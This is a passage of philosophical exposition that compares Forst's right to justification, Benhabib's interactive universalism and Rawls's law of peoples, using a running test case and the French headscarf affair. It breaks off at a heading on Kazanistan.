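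### The regress objection

In *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons* (2020), the philosopher Thomas Besch doubts that anyone could apply Forst's criteria. He first considers the literal reading, on which a norm is valid only if all those affected could accept it from their actual point of view. Some husbands believe that marriage entitles them to force their wives to have sex, so they cannot accept a norm that forbids it. Most other people cannot accept a norm that permits it. Neither norm would be valid, and the same would happen wherever people disagree deeply enough.

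Forst avoids this result by counting only reasonable rejections. But he explains "reasonable" as "reciprocal and general", and Besch argues that this leads to a regress. Whether the husband's objection counts depends on whether others can reasonably reject his reason for it. Whether their rejection is reasonable depends on whether anyone can reasonably reject *their* reason, and so on without end. Besch concludes that nobody can have a duty to pass the test, because people cannot tell what would count as passing it, however much evidence they have. Forst could reply that moral judgements are always provisional, but that would not answer this objection.

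The regress arises if "reciprocal and general" means only "such that nobody can reasonably reject it". But reciprocity of content means more than that, and Besch treats it as unproblematic. The husband claims a power over his wife's body that he would never give her over his, and we can see this without examining an endless series of reasons.

The objection has more force in the case of a husband who says that men and women have different roles, and that he would accept the wife's role if he were a woman. In his own view, he treats like cases alike. Anyone who disagrees has to say that sex is not a relevant difference here, which the criteria alone do not establish. They might exclude his belief about roles as a value he is imposing on her, but he could say the same of her belief in equality. Besch credits Benhabib with noticing that reciprocity of reasons is hard to define precisely, and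 he counts her 2015 article on Forst, *The Uses and Abuses of Kantian Rigorism*, among the sympathetic criticisms of this part of the theory. People can use the criteria to identify plain privilege, but in a disputed case they also need a view about which differences matter.

Besch also asks how demanding the standard of reasonableness should be. If it is very demanding, ordinary people's objections will rarely meet it, and the veto will not protect them. If it is easy to meet, more objections will count and the deadlock will return. He thinks people must first decide how much influence each person ought to have, and that they cannot use Forst's criteria to decide this.

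The choice also affects what the veto is. On what Besch calls the weak reading, an objection never counts against a norm that is already justified. A philosopher could then work out alone which norms are valid, and the veto would add nothing. On the strong reading, which he thinks fits Forst's more recent work better, a norm is not justified as long as somebody validly objects to it. Forst wants justification to happen both in actual procedures and in people's best judgement of what they could justify to each other. Critics can then challenge an unfair vote and voters can correct the critics, but this does not settle which is right if a fair procedure and a careful judgement disagree.

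### Equal standing as a disputed value

Besch (2015), in *On the Right to Justification and Discursive Respect*, challenges Forst's starting point by arguing that people can reasonably dispute whether everyone deserves equal respect as someone to whom others must justify themselves. If so, Forst has shown only what follows for people who already grant this respect. In *Reflections on the Foundations of Human Rights*, Besch adds that the value of having this standing, in which a person's acceptance helps make a norm valid, is controversial. Moral realists, who think norms are right or wrong whatever anyone accepts, may want people's agreement much as a doctor wants a patient's consent, without thinking that it makes the diagnosis true. Besch concludes that Forst should defend this standing openly as part of a good life, which is the kind of ethical argument Forst wanted to avoid.

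Forst replies to part of this in his 2016 article. He denies that the right rests on any interest people have in being respected, and says that others owe it even to those who express no such interest. So he need not claim that having a say makes a person's life better. But this does not answer someone who denies that everyone has equal standing. Forst can call the denial unreasonable only by criteria that the other person does not accept, and he admits that they cannot be proved from neutral ground. His theory is therefore strongest among people who already think they owe each other reasons and disagree about what that involves.

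In the test case, Forst's criteria weaken the jurist's argument for a total ban, because he cannot bind the rest of the world by appealing to what God entrusted to human beings. The woman's objection to the ban meets them, since she claims no protection against death in childbirth that she would refuse to anyone else. But the jurist could still oppose the general permission on the grounds that children would have to live with irreversible changes they had no part in choosing, a reason people of any faith or none could share. A norm allowing only changes that protect life might survive both objections, although people would still argue about which changes those are. The labourer has the same right to reasons as the other two, and the council cannot give it up for him by agreeing to a draft.

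## Forst's argument that a culture's claim to respect depends on its members

The council of jurists might answer that outsiders have no business asking what the woman or the labourer thinks. Its society is a whole way of life that grew over centuries, it could say, and foreigners who demand equal rights for each member would damage it. Forst examines this answer in a chapter of *The Right to Justification* on human rights. He accepts that some governments use human rights as a cover for their own political or economic aims, and that others complain of neocolonialism as a cover for oppression at home. Both can happen in the same dispute, so he thinks it is a trap to side with one complaint in general. He asks instead what the council has to assume when it asks for respect. His argument runs roughly as follows:

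1. The defender of a culture asks outsiders not to impose rights such as religious freedom, gender equality or democratic participation, because this would violate the culture's integrity.
2. "Integrity" means both that the culture forms a whole and that it deserves respect.
3. It deserves respect because its members find their lives meaningful through belonging to it, so whoever damages the whole also damages them.
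4. This is true only if the members accept the culture as their own and nobody has forced them to.
5. If a member objects, the defender cannot dismiss her objection as foreign, because she is one of the people whose acceptance the defender relied on.
6. Those in charge must therefore answer her with reasons. If they use force, they give up the ground on which they asked for respect.

A defender might resist the third premise. People sometimes value a dying language or an old cathedral apart from any good it does them, and someone could value a culture in the same way. But that person can no longer complain that foreigners are harming the culture's members, and would have trouble explaining why living people must keep up a tradition for others to admire. La Vie des idées summarises Forst's position as being that defending a culture's integrity is a noble cause as long as it means first of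 all defending the people who belong to it.

Forst grants that believers do not think their faith is true because they agreed to it, so the fourth premise may seem to get religion wrong. The jurist obeys the religious law because he thinks God gave it. But when he asks unbelievers to respect the law, he is asking them to respect what his people believe, so it matters whether his people do believe it.

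Forst first imagines a state with a single culture, to give its defender the best case. He then drops the assumption, because looking more closely at a culture reveals more disagreement within it. Outsiders who accept the rulers' account of the culture would misunderstand it and would also wrong the dissenters by treating them as strangers in their own society.

Forst writes that a culture's claim to integrity already presupposes the right to justification, but these premises show only that it presupposes acceptance. People can accept an arrangement out of habit or for poor reasons, while the right to justification requires reasons that meet Forst's criteria of reciprocity and generality. Relatedly, Newey (2016), in *The Justification of Basic Rights*, doubts whether a right to justification is a condition of taking part in an exchange of reasons. To keep up morale, an officer may explain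 his orders without thinking that his soldiers have any right to an explanation.

### Objections from inside

Rulers often say that a woman who criticises her society has picked up Western ideas. Forst replies by quoting the Indian feminist philosopher Uma Narayan. In *Contesting cultures* (1997), Narayan writes of a pain that came before school and "Westernization", and of a call to rebellion that was "not conceptual or English, but in the mother-tongue". Forst reads this as the experience of a daughter who sees her mother suffer in a patriarchal society. Narayan also rejects the idea that cultures are closed off from one another and that their members all think alike. She says critics often feel strongly about a practice because they live with it.

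Forst's argument does not depend on how often such objections arise without foreign influence, which one person's testimony cannot show. Even if the woman in the test case had got all her ideas from a foreign book, she would still be a member of her society, and the council would still be relying on her acceptance when it spoke of a shared way of life.

An objector also does not need a liberal idea of autonomy, on which each person designs her own life. Forst expects people in traditional societies to speak of honour or dignity in their own terms, and to want a more just society that they can recognise as theirs. He attributes autonomy to them only in the sense that they refuse to be ignored or used, and ask for reasons when others make rules for them. The woman who asks the council to admit women can still believe that religious law should govern her whole life. A strict traditionalist may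 answer that even asking for reasons shows a lack of obedience, but he then has to concede, as Forst wants him to, that obedient members accept the culture and she does not.

A culture that has lost its integrity in this sense has lost one argument for being left alone. That alone does not permit outsiders to intervene, since they may have neither good reasons nor enough knowledge to do so. Similarly, if a father claims to speak for his family and his daughter contradicts him, he can no longer speak for her, but her objection does not entitle the neighbours to enter the house by force.

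Forst defends intervention separately, through a duty to help people whose basic rights are systematically violated. He prefers that this be done by building international institutions for the purpose. He argues that those who intervene must justify their actions to the people they claim to help and to everyone else directly affected, and that this requirement is strictest when they use force. They should aim to enable the victims to demand justifications and shape their own institutions, after which the victims' decisions are no longer the outsiders' concern.

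### Walzer's right of reiteration

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argues that justice within a community follows the understandings its members share. But he also recognises universal "rights of reiteration", rights to act autonomously and to form attachments according to a particular understanding of the good life. The name reflects the idea that each people repeats, in its own way, what other peoples have done in theirs. According to Walzer, people commonly act immorally by denying others the moral agency and creative powers that they claim for themselves.

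Forst agrees, but objects that Walzer applies the principle only to communities and nations, when it should also hold between individuals in a state. If a nation may refuse to live by its neighbours' pattern, the woman may similarly refuse to live by the council's.

Extending the right of reiteration from nations to persons is harder than Forst makes it look. A nation can usually make its own choices while its neighbours continue as before, but the woman wants to change an institution that she shares with the jurist. They cannot each have their own council and still live under one law. Between members of one society, the right of reiteration must therefore become a right to help shape common rules, and for that Forst needs his own theory as well as Walzer's principle.

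The two also disagree about where a universal morality comes from. Walzer looks for values that different cultures happen to share, and gives those cultures' full moralities priority over this thin overlap. Forst objects that a list of shared values does not include a procedure for working out what people owe each other. He compares moralities to homes, which may differ greatly as long as each member can find a justifiable place in her own.

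Walzer later moved somewhat closer to Forst's position. In *Thick and Thin* (1994) he required that members actually share the understandings in question, and not as a result of "radical coercion". Elsewhere he recognised a right to refuse the status of an object, such as a commodity or a slave. But much of the pressure that families and teachers put on people is not radical coercion, and Forst's word "uncoerced" also leaves unclear how much pressure is too much.

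### Hard cases

Forst's premise requires that members accept their culture, but they may be silent for other reasons, such as the imprisonment of critics. The culture's defender must therefore be able to show outsiders that the members really accept it. If people can complain safely and have heard of the alternatives, their silence is fairly good evidence of acceptance. The argument then favours the culture, because its claim to respect is stronger the more its members agree without coercion. The labourer's silence about the hierarchy is not evidence of this kind, and Forst can say so without appealing to any general right to justification.

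Forst's argument faces a harder case when members sincerely endorse their own lower rank. If the women of a society, safe and well informed, believe that men should govern, a critic cannot use the integrity argument against the arrangement. By Forst's own reasoning, that argument strengthens the society's claim to respect. Anyone who still thinks the arrangement unjust has to rely on the general principle and say that the men claim an authority they would not accept from women.

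Since the women keep their right to justification even if they do not care about it, Forst can hold that outsiders should leave them alone and also that nobody may stop them from changing their minds. The integrity argument alone supports part of this, because mothers cannot accept a culture on behalf of their daughters. If the men punished the first daughter who disagreed, they could no longer claim that her generation freely accepts the culture.

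Critics of such societies are often tempted to disbelieve the women who endorse them. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, the legal scholar Leti Volpp argues that people who set feminism against multiculturalism assume that minority women are victims of their cultures, as if subordinating women were integral only to certain cultures. Her criticism does not prove that any particular woman's endorsement is free, but it does mean that a critic needs some evidence of pressure beyond his dislike of the woman's answer.

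A girl whose parents and teachers have always told her that her opinion counts for less may grow up to agree with them, though nobody ever threatened her. In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* (2014), where Forst debates several critics, the philosopher Amy Allen objects that he treats justification mainly as something the weak use against the powerful, when the powerful also use it to rationalise their position. She also points to feminist, queer and postcolonial theorists who argue that the Enlightenment idea of practical reason helped to define women and colonised peoples as less than fully rational. If people learn what counts as a good reason from those who dominate them, their agreement proves little, and domination may have shaped an outsider's idea of a good reason just as much.

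Forst replies that his theory can explain this. He thinks power works by getting people to accept reasons, whether good or bad. A kidnapper has power over a family only while they take his threat seriously, and once they stop, he has only violence. In the same way, patriarchy has power over people who think it natural or willed by God. Forst calls a justification of subordination ideological if people could not share it in a discussion where they were free and equal, and he says we can judge this without knowing anyone's "true interests". As for practical reason, he grants that people have often used the word "reasonable" to exclude and oppress others, but thinks they can discover this only by reasoning better.

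That is a good answer to Allen, but it makes the integrity argument depend again on Forst's general principle. The argument was attractive because it started from what a culture's defender already claimed. A defender who denies that men and women are equal has not agreed that acceptance counts only when free and equal people could share the reasons for it. Forst could use milder tests that the defender might accept, such as whether the women would still hold their view after talking among themselves, or if they could leave without losing their children. These tests would expose some of the pressure on the women, though probably not the influence of what the girl learned before she could question it.

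Albena Azmanova considers the right to justification a potent tool against domination that lies in relationships or social structures, but thinks Forst misses "systemic domination", in which the system of social relations makes demands on everyone. Suppose families in a district marry off their daughters very young because a family that waits will find no husbands. Parents and daughters may all regret the custom, and there is no council to petition. Forst has a partial reply. He counts it as injustice when people treat an arrangement that subordinates some of them as fate although they could change it, and the families could change this custom together. But each family can truthfully say that it had no choice, so a demand for reasons may achieve little.

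Forst writes that all members must be able to recognise their institutions as their own, yet he also treats integrity as a matter of degree. Taken strictly, the first statement would let one unreasonable objector in a million destroy a culture's claim to respect. If only the degree of integrity matters, one slave among a million contented people hardly weakens the claim, though she is wronged as much as if there were thousands like her. The sensible course is to let the number of people who object affect how far outsiders should defer to the culture, but not whether its rulers owe her an answer.

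Forst then needs the general principle to determine what counts as a good answer. The lone objector might instead be a landowner who wants his serfs back. He rejects his society's institutions as sincerely as the slave rejects hers, so the integrity argument supports both equally. The qualified veto rules out his claim but not hers, because he demands a power over others that he would never let them have over him.

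Even this may not settle every dispute among insiders. Michael Maidan, in a review of *The Right to Justification*, objects that Forst leaves no room for tragic conflicts, in which the two sides rely on equally tenable but irreconcilable principles. He thinks people resolve such conflicts better by trading concessions. Forst could reply that a fair procedure may decide between options when nobody can validly reject either. This answer is adequate for many disputes, but less so when the losers would have to give up something they consider sacred.

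The integrity argument fails against authorities who do not claim cultural integrity. Suppose the council stops appealing to culture and says that God gave the law and that it binds everyone, even if the whole population hates it. Forst concedes in a note that such theocratic defences exist, and says only that they cannot use a strong idea of cultural integrity. To criticise the council, he has to argue that anyone who makes a moral claim owes reciprocal and general reasons to those it binds.

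Besch, in *On a Reflexive Case for Human Rights*, denies that this follows from making the claim. An account of what people commit themselves to when they make moral claims has to fit both those who share Forst's theory and moral realists, who hold that a norm's rightness does not depend on anyone accepting it. Besch argues that any account that fits both groups is too weak to imply Forst's requirement. Forst, answering another critic, says that people who reject the duty to justify can still reason and act but are not fully reasonable in moral matters, a judgment the jurist could accept.

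If the council argues this way, however, it can no longer ask unbelievers to respect the law as the expression of a people's life. It must convert them or give them another reason not to interfere, such as peace. Forst's argument is most effective against rulers who speak of God at home and of culture abroad, as some may prefer to do. If the council tells foreign delegates that a ban on redesigning human nature protects what its people hold sacred, the delegates may ask whether the woman and the labourer agree.

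## Benhabib's interactive universalism

Benhabib would want a delegate to ask the woman not only whether she agrees with the ban, but also what childbirth is like in her district, what her faith means to her, and what she would keep of her society if she could change it. Otherwise he would be reasoning about somebody he had partly made up. In *Situating the Self*, Benhabib (1992) defended moral universalism against feminists, postmodernists and communitarians (who think people draw their values from their communities), but she granted these critics a good deal. She concluded that universalism should be "interactive not legislative", which means no philosopher can lay down the norms for everyone else.

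### The generalized other and the concrete other

Benhabib describes two ways of regarding another person. The *generalized other* has the same moral rights as oneself, can reason, has a sense of justice and pursues some idea of a good life. The *concrete other* is a unique individual with a life history, a temperament, needs and limitations. Hospital staff regard a patient as a generalized other when they give him the same place in the queue as anyone else with his illness. A nurse regards him as a concrete other when she remembers that his brother died in surgery and that he hides his pain from his daughter.

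She thinks of these as two ends of a continuum, from the respect people owe everybody to the care they owe those closest to them. Both matter to the patient. His rights protect him from a nurse who dislikes him, but hospital staff who knew only his rights could still treat him badly while treating him the same as everyone else.

The terms come from Benhabib's essay *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, which deals with a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people's moral reasoning in stages, with impartial principles at the top. Carol Gilligan objected that his ranking undervalued reasoning about particular relationships, which she heard more often from women. Benhabib thought philosophers had mistaken one part of moral life for the whole, but she did not conclude that women need a separate morality.

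Benhabib calls a theory *substitutionalist* if the theorist treats one group's experience, usually that of educated men with property, as the experience of human beings in general, and imagines everyone's point of view on that basis. Suppose a committee of such men is designing a pension scheme. Each tries to be fair by asking whether he would accept it if he were someone else, but he imagines himself only as another employee, so they agree to base pensions on years of employment. A woman who has raised four children and nursed her husband's mother would tell them that she has worked as long as they have.

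Part of Benhabib's objection is logical. To reverse perspectives, I need someone whose perspective differs from mine. If I remove everything that distinguishes people from each other, only my own view is left. She also thinks that leaving women out made these theories less accurate as well as less fair, and that philosophers therefore cannot repair them by adding women afterwards.

Actual participants in a discussion can also change what is discussed. Philosophers have often treated housework and childcare as private matters, outside the scope of justice. Benhabib wants the participants to decide what counts as private, because a rule that excluded such topics would silence the people most likely to raise them.

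Benhabib also expects less of the conversation than Habermas does. She regards universal agreement as an illusion and aims instead at what the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt called enlarged thinking, in which a person forms a judgement by anticipating what others would say. Reversing perspectives shows a willingness to reach some reasonable agreement but does not guarantee one. A deadlock like the one between the woman and the jurist therefore does not refute Benhabib's theory, but it does leave them without a decision. To reach one, she relies on political procedures that are open and fair to everyone.

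In her essay *Asymmetrical Reciprocity*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young doubted that people can reverse perspectives at all. A sighted man who shuts his eyes to imagine blindness learns what it would be like to lose his sight suddenly. He learns very little about a woman who has been blind from birth, yet he may feel sure that he understands her. Benhabib had told earlier critics that people correct such misunderstandings by talking about them. This is a fair answer as long as the blind woman is present and he believes her, but it also means that understanding depends much more on listening than on imagination.

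### Two moral premises

Benhabib's first premise, *universal respect*, is that everyone capable of speech and action has a right to take part in the moral conversation. The second, *egalitarian reciprocity*, is that every participant has the same rights to raise topics, ask for reasons and question the rules of the conversation. Both premises resemble Habermas's rules of argument, but she treats them as moral from the start and so avoids the gap that Forst found in Habermas's theory.

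Given these premises, Benhabib thinks (D) is a sufficient test and (U) is redundant. In her view, (U)'s added requirement about the effects on everyone's interests mostly creates confusion about whether consequences decide what is right. (U) also suggests that there is a general interest to discover, whereas she treats it as an ideal that guides discussion. Suppose all members of a sect accept a rule allowing punishments so harsh that nobody dares to complain afterwards. A defender of (U) has to ask whether they accepted the rule freely and how it affects their interests. Benhabib can object more directly that the punishments destroy the members' ability to take part as equals.

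Benhabib therefore has to defend the premises themselves. In *In Defense of Universalism*, Benhabib (1994) observed that theorists disagree less about the minimal content of universal respect than about whether it can be justified rationally. Even sceptics about this, such as the American philosopher Richard Rorty, would accept some version of the principle. That is reassuring in a debate among Western academics, but it does not show that the jurist, who is not one of them, would accept it too. In a later article, *Otro universalismo*, Benhabib uses Arendt's phrase "the right to have rights" for a single basic moral right, that of every human being to be recognised by others, and to recognise them in turn, as a person entitled to moral respect and legally protected rights. This is close to Forst's starting point, and someone who denies that people have equal standing can reject it for the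 same reason.

Benhabib's *Situating the Self* describes the moral point of view as a stage, usually called "postconventional", that people reach when they stop equating what is right with what their society accepts. *Interactive Universalism, the Concrete Other, and Discourse Ethics*, a paper in the sociology of morality, objects that she in effect makes postconventional Western modernism the judge of other cultures' practices. She had denied that the stage belongs to the West, saying that most high cultures can produce this questioning of accepted norms. But a culture that can produce it may still value obedience more, and her word "stage" implies that such a culture is behind. Thomas McCarthy compares her with Habermas on discourse and development in the first chapter of *Another Universalism*, a volume on her work edited by Eich, Jurkevics and colleagues.

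### Cultures as contested stories

In *The Struggle over Culture*, Benhabib argues that conservatives who fear cultural mixing and progressives who want to preserve cultures often make the same mistakes. They assume that cultures are wholes with clear boundaries, and that one can describe a group's culture in a way nobody would dispute. When they notice that groups and cultures do not match, they assume the mismatch makes no difference to policy.

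Benhabib thinks that members of a culture know it through stories about it, and that they dispute these stories. People identify an action by describing it, and they also judge it. If the women of a household serve the men first, a grandmother may call it respect, her son habit, and her granddaughter an insult. An outsider who wrote down any one of these as the custom's meaning would be taking sides.

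Benhabib illustrates how this can happen with Narayan's account of *sati*, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. The practice was marginal even to many Hindu communities. British colonial officials found it revolting but feared unrest if they banned it, so they asked whether it was a religious practice, which they thought they should tolerate, or only a custom. They consulted Indian religious scholars because they expected scripture to settle the question, as they thought it would for Christians. But Hinduism has no single core text, and few passages clearly endorsed the practice. Years of negotiation between officials and local elites obscured the differences between regions and castes and made *sati* look like a central Indian tradition. The officials were trying to respect a culture, but they helped to change it by asking its authorities to define it.

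On Benhabib's view, a council of jurists cannot find out what its people believe by consulting its own texts. The council may still report the majority view correctly, since a contested culture can have one.

### Three conditions for group practices

Some democracies, including India, Israel and Canada, let cultural or religious groups govern certain matters themselves, such as marriage and inheritance. Benhabib's book *The Claims of Culture* accepts some arrangements of this kind. The chapter *Who are “We”?* (2002) sets out three conditions:

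1. *Egalitarian reciprocity*: members of a minority must not, because they belong to it, have fewer civil, political, economic or cultural rights than the majority. (Here the term refers to legal rights, not to turns in a conversation.)
2. *Voluntary self-ascription*: the state must not assign people to a group automatically by birth, or let the group control membership at the individual's expense. Benhabib thinks it desirable to ask people at some point in adult life whether they accept their membership.
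3. *Freedom of exit and association*: anyone may leave the group, though leaving may cost her some privileges.

The first condition is demanding. If a community's law gives daughters half of what sons inherit, and the general law gives both equal shares, a daughter has fewer rights because she belongs to the community. The state therefore may not enforce the community's law against her.

*Comments on Seyla Benhabib, The Claims of Culture* objects that the second condition may not fit how group membership works. Under Jewish religious law, the child of a Jewish mother is Jewish whatever he says about it. Benhabib could answer that her condition governs what the state does. Rabbis may go on counting him as a Jew, but the state should not send his divorce to a rabbinical court unless he accepts its authority. The critic also objects that she applies identical conditions to all cultures, when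 the central problem is the unequal relation between a largely secular majority and traditional minorities. This description seems right, since a secular majority can satisfy the second condition without noticing, while a community founded on birth and obligation has to change how it works. That does not mean the community should be exempt, because a daughter most needs the conditions where they are hardest for her community to meet.

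The right to leave may also be of little use in practice. A woman who leaves a religious farming settlement may lose her land, her friends and her mother's company. Benhabib distinguishes formal costs, such as lost land rights, from informal ones, such as ostracism, and says that the state may regulate the formal costs. The state could require the settlement to pay the woman for her share of the land, but not stop her mother and friends from shunning her. The right to leave also doesn't help someone who wants to stay and change the rules.

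Benhabib supports local assemblies, power sharing and efforts to help minorities organise, but she does not favour allotting seats by culture, ethnicity or religion. She wants members of a minority to be free to vote for other parties and form alliances with people outside it. An assembly with one seat for each culture would need someone to state each culture's position, but its members usually disagree about what that position is.

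### The French headscarf affair

Benhabib uses her idea of *democratic iterations* to explain how such arguments can change the law. Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher, held that people who repeat a word never reproduce its earlier meaning exactly. *Reclaiming Universalism* (Benhabib, 2004) applies this to laws and rights. A right already has authority when new people invoke it in circumstances its drafters had not considered. Others resist, and the public, the courts and the legislature argue about the right until its meaning changes slightly. A right that nobody invokes any more loses its authority.

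In France the argument concerned freedom of conscience and *laïcité*, the principle that the state and its public institutions are neutral towards religion. On 19 October 1989 Ernest Chenière, a headmaster in Creil, forbade three girls, Fatima, Leila and Samira, to attend class with their heads covered. The school and the girls' parents had reached a compromise under which the girls were encouraged to go without scarves. The girls wore scarves anyway, apparently on the advice of Daniel Youssouf Leclerq, a former president of a national federation of Muslims.

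Benhabib takes this contact as a sign that the girls were making a conscious political gesture, though it could equally mean that an adult was using them. She accepts that they may have acted from conviction, fear, defiance and a teenage wish for attention all at once.

In November the education minister, Lionel Jospin, referred the matter to the Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government and is the highest administrative court. It answered that pupils who wore religious signs were exercising their freedom of expression, which was compatible with *laïcité*. But they could not wear signs in a way that amounted to pressure, provocation or propaganda, or that disrupted the school. The Conseil let school authorities judge when a pupil had crossed these limits, so a girl's freedom to wear a headscarf depended on what her headmaster thought it meant.

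The dispute continued in 1994, when a later minister, François Bayrou, issued guidelines that allowed discreet religious symbols, but he did not count the veil as one of them. Schools excluded twenty-three girls in November 1996, after another decision by the Conseil. A commission under Bernard Stasi then described the scarf as part of a growing political threat to *laïcité*. On 10 February 2004 the National Assembly voted by 494 to 36, with 31 abstentions, to ban conspicuous religious symbols in state schools. The ban also covered large crosses and Jewish skullcaps, but Muslim dress was its main target.

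In 1989 neutrality was chiefly a duty of the public service, and within limits, the Conseil protected pupils' choice of dress. After 2004 pupils also had to look neutral.

Meanwhile, some Muslim women were giving the scarf a new meaning. Karima Debza, an Algerian-born mother of three who could not find work because she wore one, told a reporter that the scarf was "part of me" and that people had to "educate the state" about it. Benhabib points out that Debza was presenting a traditional sign of female modesty as a matter of personal conscience, which French law claims to protect.

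Politicians, teachers, judges and intellectuals all took part in the debate, but hardly anyone asked the girls for their views. According to Benhabib, those views reached the public mainly through interviews by two sociologists, Françoise Gaspard and Farhad Khosrokhavar, and a 2004 book of conversations with two sisters, Alma and Lila Lévy. She thinks that girls of fifteen and sixteen could explain themselves and that their schools should have let them. She would also have expected the girls to answer questions, such as how they meant to treat the beliefs of other religions. She admits that hearing them might not have changed the Conseil's decision.

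In Germany, Fereshta Ludin did get a hearing. She was a German citizen of Afghan origin and a qualified teacher, but the state of Baden-Württemberg refused to let her teach in a headscarf. She took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decided it in September 2003. Benhabib describes the court as ruling against Ludin, but the passages she quotes are more favourable. The court found that the refusal conflicted with Ludin's freedom of conscience and her equal access to public office, and that it lacked a sufficient legal basis, though the state legislature was free to create one. Baden-Württemberg soon passed a ban that did not include Christian and Jewish symbols. Ludin was heard, and the judges largely accepted her argument about her rights, but the majority could still legislate against her.

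### Does iteration justify anything?

France's ban followed almost fifteen years of public argument, several rounds of legal review and an overwhelming vote in an elected assembly. If democratic iteration made norms valid, the ban would be about as valid as a norm can be, yet Benhabib calls it unfair. She says that the validity of universal norms must rest on "independent normative grounds", because iterations can go wrong. The parties may merely bargain, or a frightened majority may oppress a minority.

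The independent grounds are presumably universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Iteration contributes partly by settling details that rights leave open. Britain has an established church and Germany collects a church tax, yet both recognise religious freedom. A people has to choose within the limits a right sets, and a fair argument gives members who would have chosen differently a reason to accept the result. Iteration may also reveal that a right was too narrow. Benhabib says that people discover this only when a group they had left out claims the right for itself.

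This division of labour is sensible, but it weakens her criticism of the French law. She objects that nobody listened to the girls, which is a complaint about procedure, and that freedom of conscience should have outweighed *laïcité*, which is a complaint about substance. If the Assembly had heard the girls at length and then voted the same way, only the second objection would remain. Iteration cannot support that objection, since the Assembly's interpretation of *laïcité* was itself the result of an iteration. Benhabib would have to argue, much as Forst does, that the majority lacked reasons the girls could share.

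Benhabib defines democratic iterations as taking place in liberal democracies, and in *Another Cosmopolitanism* (2006) she says that only strong democracies can reinterpret universal norms in this way. Women in France could "talk back to the state", as she puts it, because the state had sent them to school and did not imprison them for arguing. She predicted that they would in time question the Islamic traditions they were defending, too. Where critics risk prison, people may still reinterpret the law among themselves, but nobody has to answer them. The legal scholar Robert Cover, on whom she draws, noticed that folk and underground cultures reinterpret the law even under the most authoritarian governments.

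Humanity as a whole has no legislature either. Benhabib relies on treaties, courts and international civil society, which she thinks have made governments justify exclusion better, so that they can no longer simply say their people wanted it. The headscarf cases are rather weak evidence for this, because, as she reports, women from several countries challenged the bans in the European Court of Human Rights and the court repeatedly accepted them. Her German example is better. The Constitutional Court refused to let resident foreigners vote in local elections but left the legislature free to change the definition of citizenship. The legislature then changed it, and more of the foreigners could become citizens.

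Habermas had already largely made room for the concrete other. He wanted people to take each other's perspectives in real dialogue, and his later version of (U) mentions each individual's interests and values, so the two theories are closer than the word "substitutionalist" suggests. They still differ about what people may bring to the discussion. Habermas separates questions of justice from questions of the good life and ranks justice first, while Benhabib lets the participants dispute that separation. She also worries more about people who cannot yet express their grievance in terms that others recognise as a public claim. Umur Basdas, in a chapter of the volume edited by Eich and colleagues, goes further and treats nature as a concrete other. But a forest cannot correct the people who speak for it, so they are again substituting what they imagine for an actual answer.

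In the test case, Benhabib would want to hear from the society's members themselves what they believe about redesigning human nature, rather than take the council's word for it. The society is not a minority inside a liberal state, so her three conditions apply only by analogy, but the men-only council would clearly fail the first. The woman could attempt an iteration of her own. She accepts that God entrusted the human form to human beings, and she could argue that whoever holds something in trust must look after it, which includes keeping mothers alive. The jurist would then have to answer an argument drawn from his own faith. But the council does not have to follow the advice it hears, so it could listen to her and still send its delegates off with the same draft. The labourer still has not heard of the norm, and so could not argue about it at all.

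## Rawls's alternative: representing peoples instead of persons

Rawls would accept a council's answer as the answer of its whole society if the society met certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, his writings on the law of peoples describe a foreign policy for liberal societies that aims at lasting peace and tolerance. He was not planning a worldwide discussion of values, but he had to decide who may speak for whom in order to work out how a liberal society should treat societies that are not liberal.

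### Peoples rather than states

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes five kinds of society. Liberal peoples have constitutional democracies. Decent peoples do not, but they consult their members. Only liberal and decent peoples, which he calls well-ordered, belong to his Society of Peoples. Outlaw states refuse to follow its rules. Burdened societies are too poor, or too damaged by their history, to build good institutions without help. Benevolent absolutisms honour human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions.

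Rawls avoids the word "state" because states have traditionally claimed a right to make war for their own advantage and to do as they like with the people inside their borders. Rawls's peoples have governments too, but they also have a moral character, in that they offer other peoples fair terms and keep to them as long as the others do. The members of a liberal people have what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", which make them want to live under one government. Rawls knows that conquest and migration have mixed most populations, so he does not require a common language or history. He begins with the simple case and hopes his principles will later fit the harder ones.

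The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2000) objects that the populations of actual states are not peoples in this sense. He argues that Rawls overlooks this and so offers no principles for conflicts between groups within a state. This is a serious objection to a theory of representation, because a delegate cannot give a people's answer if the population he comes from is not a people.

### Three imagined meetings

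Rawls imagines a meeting, which he calls the original position, where people's representatives choose principles. A "veil of ignorance" hides from them whatever might make them partial. A representative who does not know whether the person she speaks for is rich or poor, devout or atheist, has no reason to favour the rich or the devout. Rawls thinks this models conditions we already consider fair, but he says we must still check whether we can endorse the resulting principles.

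As Forst counts them, there are three such meetings:

1. Representatives of the citizens of one liberal society choose the principles for its basic institutions. Rawls treats this society as closed, so people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death.
2. Representatives of liberal peoples choose principles for relations between peoples. They do not know the size of their territory or population, their natural resources or their level of economic development.
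3. Representatives of decent peoples consider the same principles and, Rawls argues, adopt them too.

The individual members of a decent society do not appear in any of these meetings. Decent peoples join only after the liberal peoples have drawn up the principles.

Rawls sets out eight principles for relations between peoples. Peoples are free and independent, and they are equal and parties to the agreements that bind them. They must keep their treaties and not intervene in each other's affairs. They may go to war only in self-defence, and they must observe limits on how they fight. They must honour human rights and help societies whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government.

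Rawls requires peoples to honour only a few human rights. Everyone has a right to life, which includes the means of subsistence, and to freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation. Everyone also has a right to personal property, to enough freedom of conscience to practise a religion, and to laws that treat like cases alike. The list leaves out equality of the sexes, equal freedom of conscience and a right to vote. Its purpose is to limit what a government may do within its own borders. A society that violates these rights may face sanctions or, in grave cases, intervention, even if it never accepted those rights.

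### Kazanistan

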